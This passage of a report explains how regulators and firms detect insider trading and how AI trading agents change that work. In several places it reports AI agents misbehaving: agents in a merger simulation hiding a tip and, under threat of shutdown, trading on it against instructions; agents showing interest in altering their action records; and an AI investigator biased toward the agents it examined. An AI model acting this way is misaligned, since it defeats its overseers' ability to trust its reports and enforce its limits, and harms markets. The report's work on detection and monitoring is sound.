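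When customers use their own agents, the FCA expects firms to work out how to recognise an agent, what its owner has allowed it to do, and what happens if something goes wrong. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA's guidance for consumers describes approving each transaction or setting limits in advance. Having to approve the trade would have helped the paralegal only if the request had included the agent's reason for buying the shares.

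Technology companies may need the FCA's authorisation if their agents give financial advice or arrange financial products, whatever the companies call themselves. The FCA can act against a developer that offers these services without authorisation. But breaking the licensing rules would not make a developer liable for insider dealing, and a customer whose agent had used a stolen secret would still have to argue about what they ought to have known.

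## Detection: finding misuse in trades and access records

When the agent in the mailbox case buys its 10,000 shares, the order looks like any other. It becomes suspicious a week later, when the client announces its offer and the shares jump from $40 towards $52. Trade surveillance is the search of orders and trades for signs of abuse. To find insider trading, investigators mostly start with an announcement that moved a price. They look for accounts that traded profitably just before it, check whether the trades were unusual for those accounts, and try to find out how the owners could have known.

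### From an alert to a case

FINRA does much of this work in the US, monitoring the markets under contract to the exchanges. Two of its managers describe the process in a FINRA podcast, *Insider Trading Detection* (2024). FINRA covers all US trading in shares, options and bonds. After important news, its staff narrow what may be millions of trades to the most suspicious accounts. They collect information about who knew the news in advance, then look for connections between those people and the traders, using sources such as social media and data on who lives or works near whom.

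An investigation takes about six to eight months. If the suspicion holds up, FINRA sends the SEC or another authority a report of 10 to 30 pages on the traders, their trading patterns and their possible sources. It made more than 450 such referrals in 2023, with about 65 people working on insider trading and front running (trading ahead of a customer's order).

The link to a source is often personal. Braine's *FINRA Plays a Vital Role in Exposing Insider Trading* describes the case of Tyler Loudon, who bought shares in TravelCenters before the oil company BP agreed to acquire it. The shares rose more than 70% on the news. FINRA asked both companies for information, and a BP manager who had worked on the deal mentioned the request to her husband, Loudon. A week later, he confessed to her that he had traded on what he had heard from her. She told her supervisor, BP's lawyers told FINRA, and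 Loudon pleaded guilty and agreed to forfeit $1.7 million. FINRA's request led to the decisive evidence before FINRA had to prove a connection.

The SEC also runs searches that start with traders instead of news. Its Analysis and Detection Center, formed in 2010, looks through 15 years of trading records for people who repeatedly made well-timed trades before corporate announcements, the Taipei Times (2016) reported. Ten such trades in a row are much harder to explain by luck than one. The center's main software project is called ARTEMIS, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Data Analysis in Insider Trading Investigations* (2019). By late 2016, searching by trader had produced nine cases, about 7% of the insider trading cases the SEC had filed since 2014. The approach should work better on an agent that misuses secrets every month than on the paralegal's agent, which did so once.

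### What US trading records contain

The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the Consolidated Audit Trail, which has been complete since July 2024. It tracks every order in US-listed shares and options from the moment a broker receives it until it is filled or cancelled. A code for each customer lets investigators follow one person's trading across several brokers. The system has largely replaced the work of piecing together trades from separate records at each exchange and broker.

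The trail no longer contains customers' names. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring the names and addresses of individual US customers, and in January 2026 it allowed the exchanges and FINRA to delete those they already held. To identify the customer behind a code, investigators now have to ask the broker, mostly through an older system called electronic blue sheets. The broker's answer includes the customer's name, address and employer, so investigators would notice that the paralegal works at the bidder's law firm.

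CFO Brew's *SEC eliminates collection of names, addresses from Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) reports an objection that the change would make it harder for regulators to understand suspicious activity. Mark Uyeda, then the SEC's acting chairman, replied that the agency had "more than sufficient investigative tools". Neither system records what the buyer had read, which is the more serious gap for AI agents.

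According to FINRA's *Key Statistics*, the average number of market events it processed each day rose from 315 billion in 2020 to 716 billion in 2024, while its yearly referrals for all kinds of market abuse fell from 1,781 to 1,369. The figures do not show whether abuse became rarer, harder to find or less worth referring.

The audit trail may change. The SEC opened a review of it in April 2026, partly because of its cost. The audit trail's 2026 budget is about $156 million, nearly three times what the agency expected when it approved the plan in 2016.

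### Suspicious transaction reports in the UK

The UK relies heavily on brokers and trading venues, which have a legal duty to look for market abuse and report it. The FCA received 3,806 suspicious transaction reports in 2025. Insider dealing accounted for 3,124 of them, or 82%, and most of the rest were about market manipulation. Of the insider dealing reports, 95% were about shares, 131 were about bonds and 24 were about commodities. Firms may see less insider dealing in bonds and commodities because there is less of it, or because they are not as good at spotting it there.

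Hickman and Rose's *Tom Bushnell helps explain 21% drop in insider dealing STORs* (2026) describes these reports as one of the main triggers for an FCA investigation. Insider dealing reports fell 21% while the FCA was stepping up its enforcement. The drop could mean that there was less insider dealing, that firms missed more of it, or that they sent fewer weak reports.

The FCA's *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026) lists gaps in some firms' surveillance, including incomplete or inaccurate data, badly set alerts, and weak testing of the models that raise them. Better analysis cannot make up for missing data. A firm's surveillance system cannot raise an alert about a new trading agent's orders if it never receives them.

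### Measuring price moves before takeovers

The FCA also estimates how often news of takeovers may leak, without trying to identify anyone. Its method is an event study, which tests whether a share did something unusual around a particular event. The test uses abnormal returns:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

*A revision of our market cleanliness statistic methodology* (Rahimi, Hainsworth and colleagues, 2024) sets out the version of the statistic the FCA now uses. The expected return is the share's average return over a 60-day comparison period, which ends more than a week before the announcement. The method adds up the abnormal returns over the 48 hours before the announcement and compares the total with those for other 48-hour stretches in the comparison period.

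Suppose the total is 4%, and only 4% of the share's earlier 48-hour stretches had a higher total. That looks unusual for the share, but the whole market may have been unusually volatile, so the researchers rank 500 other shares in the same way, each against its own history. The target counts only if it is among the top tenth, so it would not count if 100 of those shares moved even more unusually in the same 48 hours.

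Rahimi and colleagues applied this comparison to takeovers from 2020 to 2023. It flagged 20 announcements that a test against the share's own history would have missed, and left out 10 that the test would have flagged.

The FCA's *Market cleanliness statistics 2025/26* reports that 41.1% of takeover targets in 2025 had an abnormal price rise before the announcement. Some of these rises may have happened without insider trading. The test counts price rises in the top tenth as abnormal, so it would flag roughly 10% of announcements even if nothing leaked. Analysts and journalists also sometimes guess correctly which company will be the next target.

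A share price can also rise before a takeover announcement without any insider buying, because a newspaper report can push up the price and force the company to confirm the talks. White & Case's *FCA finds evidence of unusual trading ahead of 38% of takeover announcements* reports that press speculation or share price movements had forced 40% of the announcements that opened a UK takeover in 2024.

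The statistic can also miss real abuse. It covers only rises in share prices before takeovers, so it would have missed Dorozhko, who bought options before a bad earnings report. A purchase of 10,000 shares in a heavily traded company might not move the price enough for the statistic to detect.

The FCA publishes two other measures for this reason. The first is the share of price-sensitive announcements that were preceded by abnormally high trading volume, which was 8.1% in 2025 (154 of 1,898). The second is closer to what FINRA's investigators do, and covers trading by participants who do not usually trade a given security, traded heavily in the right direction before the news, and made a significant profit. In 2025, 0.5% of trading took place at a sensitive time, and 5.5% of that met all three conditions, which is about 0.03% of all trading. The FCA's *OE-M08* shows that all three measures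 rose from 2024 to 2025, but markets were also volatile, which could explain some of the increase.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose a regulator examines 1,000,000 pairs, each made up of one account and one price-moving announcement, and in 100 of them the account traded on inside information. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 real cases and 9,999 false ones.

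It therefore raises 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones (1% of 999,900), for a total of 10,089, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct. If each alert took an hour to check, five people would need a year to check them all, and they would spend nearly all of that time clearing innocent customers.

| Change to the example | Alerts | Correct alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% |
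| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 1,090 | 90 | 8.3% |
| Ten times as many tainted pairs | 10,890 | 900 | 8.3% |
| Test sample of 100 tainted and 100 clean pairs | 91 | 90 | 98.9% |

The last row shows that a laboratory test can mislead, because the same detector looks almost perfect when half the sample is tainted. Accuracy can also mislead, since a program that never raised an alert would be correct on 99.99% of the million pairs. To judge a detector, a firm needs to know how many cases it catches and how many false alarms it raises on realistic data.

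Training a machine learning program to detect insider trading can require examples labelled as lawful or unlawful, and prosecutions are an obvious source of labels. But Patel and Putniņš estimated that US regulators prosecute only about 14% of insider trading. If that is right, for every prosecuted case, about six others would be mislabelled as lawful. The program would learn to find the sort of insider whom regulators already catch, and a test using the same labels would count any others it found as false positives.

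The study of Russian procurement auctions used positive-unlabelled learning, which treats most examples as unknown instead of innocent. This makes better use of incomplete labels, but researchers still lack a list of correct answers to check the program's results against. The newswire thefts come closer to providing that list, since researchers know which announcements the hackers could read. Even there, the labels show only that somebody could have traded on an announcement and don't identify who did.

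Results from real investigations are more convincing than laboratory scores, but they are incomplete. The SEC's nine cases and FINRA's 450 referrals show that searching trade data can find insiders. Neither number measures how many innocent people the search flagged or how many insiders it missed.

### What changes when the trader is an AI agent

FINRA's methods for finding a source assume that one person told another. An AI agent has no spouse, old classmates or home address, so there may be no relationship to find. If thousands of customers use the same agent, their trades may also resemble one another for innocent reasons.

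Comparing a trade with the account's past trades also becomes less informative. The FCA's third measure depends on whether a participant usually trades the security, but an agent that reads widely may trade hundreds of securities for the first time each year. A new version of its model may also suddenly change how it trades, which would trigger false alarms.

In other ways agents are easier to investigate than people. Loudon picked up some of his information by overhearing his wife's phone calls while they both worked at home, and no computer recorded that he was listening. The agent in the mailbox case could learn of the merger plan only through a message, a file or a tool, and the firm can log all of these. If the log shows that the agent opened the plan at 9:02 and ordered the shares at 9:03, the firm's compliance staff can link the two events within minutes, while FINRA might take months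 to make the same link for a human trader.

The agent's explanation is much weaker evidence, because agents in the merger simulation often hid the tip. Its private reasoning may be more useful, as it was to METR in the Hugging Face case. But some of the agents METR studied showed an interest in altering the records of their actions, so a log is much stronger evidence if a separate system writes it and the agent has no permission to change it.

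Investigators could also rerun the agent without the secret, which is impossible with a human suspect. If it bought the target's shares in 80 of 100 runs with the merger plan and 5 of 100 without it, the plan very probably caused the purchase. This would help a firm show that its agent relied on public research, or help the regulator disprove that claim. Investigators would need the same model, instructions and data, but they may not have access to the model. METR's researchers, for example, could not run the main model in the Hugging Face attack themselves. The merger simulation already compares agents under different conditions, but using such a comparison as evidence about a real trade is still only an idea.

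### Barriers and access records for agents

Preventing a trading agent from seeing the merger plan is better than detecting misuse afterwards. An information barrier has to cover every mailbox, folder, search tool and stored memory the agent can use, as well as messages from other agents. In the merger simulation, one agent in each team gathered information for the agent that made the decision, so a barrier around the deciding agent alone would not have been enough.

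The simplest improvement in the mailbox case would be a separate address that receives only brokers' research. More generally, a firm can give an agent its own login, limit it to the files its task needs, and remove the access when the task ends. These are ordinary security practices, but they make the agent less useful because it can read less.

Such limits need testing, because in the 2026 incidents staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic relied on isolation that did not exist. But written instructions cannot replace technical limits. Under the threat of a shutdown, most teams in the merger simulation traded on the tip even when their instructions forbade it. The researchers gave every agent the tip, so they did not test how well a barrier would work. The case for barriers rests on experience with human staff and on the fact that an agent cannot use a document it has never received.

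Barriers will sometimes fail, so it helps to know where each piece of information came from. A firm could label every document on arrival with its source, the time, and the departments allowed to use it. Anything the agent wrote after reading the document, including orders, would inherit the label. If the agent read a takeover department document and then placed an order for the target's shares, the order would carry that department's label, and the firm's system could stop it before it reached the market.

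Such records could also greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose access logs show that the trader opened confidential documents about the company in only 500 of the million account-and-event pairs, and suppose those 500 include all 100 tainted pairs. The same detector would now raise 94 alerts instead of 10,089, and 90 of them would be correct. If the logs covered only half of the tainted pairs, the detector would raise about 50 alerts, and about 90% of them would still be correct, but it would catch only 45 of the 100 tainted pairs. Regulators would therefore need to keep searching the trades that have no access record.

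No single party currently holds all these records. The data holder knows who opened its files, the developer or the firm may have the agent's log, and the broker has the order. Joining them would require agreed formats and rules on how long to keep each record, since an investigation can last six to eight months. It would also create a risk, because a full log of what an agent has read itself contains confidential information. Recording only each file's name and the time it was opened would reduce that risk and often be enough to connect a document to a trade.

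Some evidence suggests that logs are useful after the event. Anthropic found its incidents by searching records of past test runs, and Hugging Face used recorded actions to reconstruct the attack. OpenAI's estimate that its current monitors would have raised an alarm before the break-in is encouraging, but a proper test would measure how often they also flag harmless runs. All of this evidence comes from computer intrusions, and no one has tested whether labels and access logs would catch an agent trading on a secret.

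### Knowing that an agent placed the order

To match an order with an agent's log, an investigator first has to know that an agent placed it. The SEC already assigns an identification number to traders who buy and sell at least two million shares or $20 million of stock in a day, or ten times that in a month, and they must give the number to their brokers. A similar number for AI agents could also identify the model and its developer. If one agent then used a leak to make purchases in 300 accounts, investigators could link them all to that agent.

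A broker can separate agents' orders from those that customers place themselves. Robinhood already does this with dedicated accounts, at least for agents that customers connect through them. The FCA expects firms to work out how to recognise customers' agents, but it has not prescribed a standard identifier. An identifier alone would also not show what an agent knew when it traded.

### Regulators' own views and tools

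The FCA's *Emerging Technology Horizon Scan 2026* (June 2026) is the regulator's first external report on future technologies. One of its three scenarios includes "synthetic market abuse", in which groups of AI agents may commit insider trading, collude or manipulate prices without anyone intending it, and existing surveillance may fail to recognise this. In the main example, a firm tells an agent to increase its holdings, and the agent turns to fraud.

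The report describes plausible futures and explicitly makes no predictions, so it is not evidence that any of this is happening. Its insider trading scenario is brief and includes no estimate of its likelihood or cost. The simulations and break-ins make the scenario more credible, but they do not show how often it would occur in a real market.

The report also describes a scenario involving false evidence, in which AI produces paperwork so consistent that firms and their supervisors cannot see misconduct. It suggests that the warning sign may one day be "suspicious perfection" instead of an anomaly. That would be a serious problem for surveillance, which depends on finding what is unusual. Records that a data holder or broker keeps independently would be harder to fake than an agent's own account, which is another reason to collect them.

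The report also warns that customers may come to accept AI agents' permission requests as casually as they accept web cookies. If so, a record that the customer approved a trade would be weak evidence that the customer understood it.

In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, a speech given the same month, FCA chief executive Rathi (2026) said the regulator was itself "exploring" agentic AI as a "first responder" to speed up its monitoring of wholesale markets. He said the FCA has a billion rows of data a day to work with and would combine the technology with its staff's judgement. He gave no test results.

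Suppose an AI agent reviewed all 10,089 alerts in the base-rate example, correctly dismissing 99% of the false ones and wrongly dismissing 10% of the true ones. Staff would receive 181 alerts, of which 81 were true. That would make the work manageable, but the agent would miss nine real cases, and the FCA would have to recheck a sample of dismissed alerts to discover this.

An AI investigator may also be biased in favour of the agents it investigates, as METR found when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the Hugging Face attack. A surveillance agent with the same bias might accept a trading agent's innocent explanation too easily. The FCA could test for this by giving its tool past cases with known outcomes and adding false explanations to some of them.

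Firms would need similar tests for the AI they buy. In a 2024 survey that the FCA cites in its priorities for wholesale markets, 34% of financial firms said they completely understood the AI they used, and 46% said they partly understood it. A firm with only a partial understanding could still run good surveillance if it checked the system's alerts against cases it already understood.
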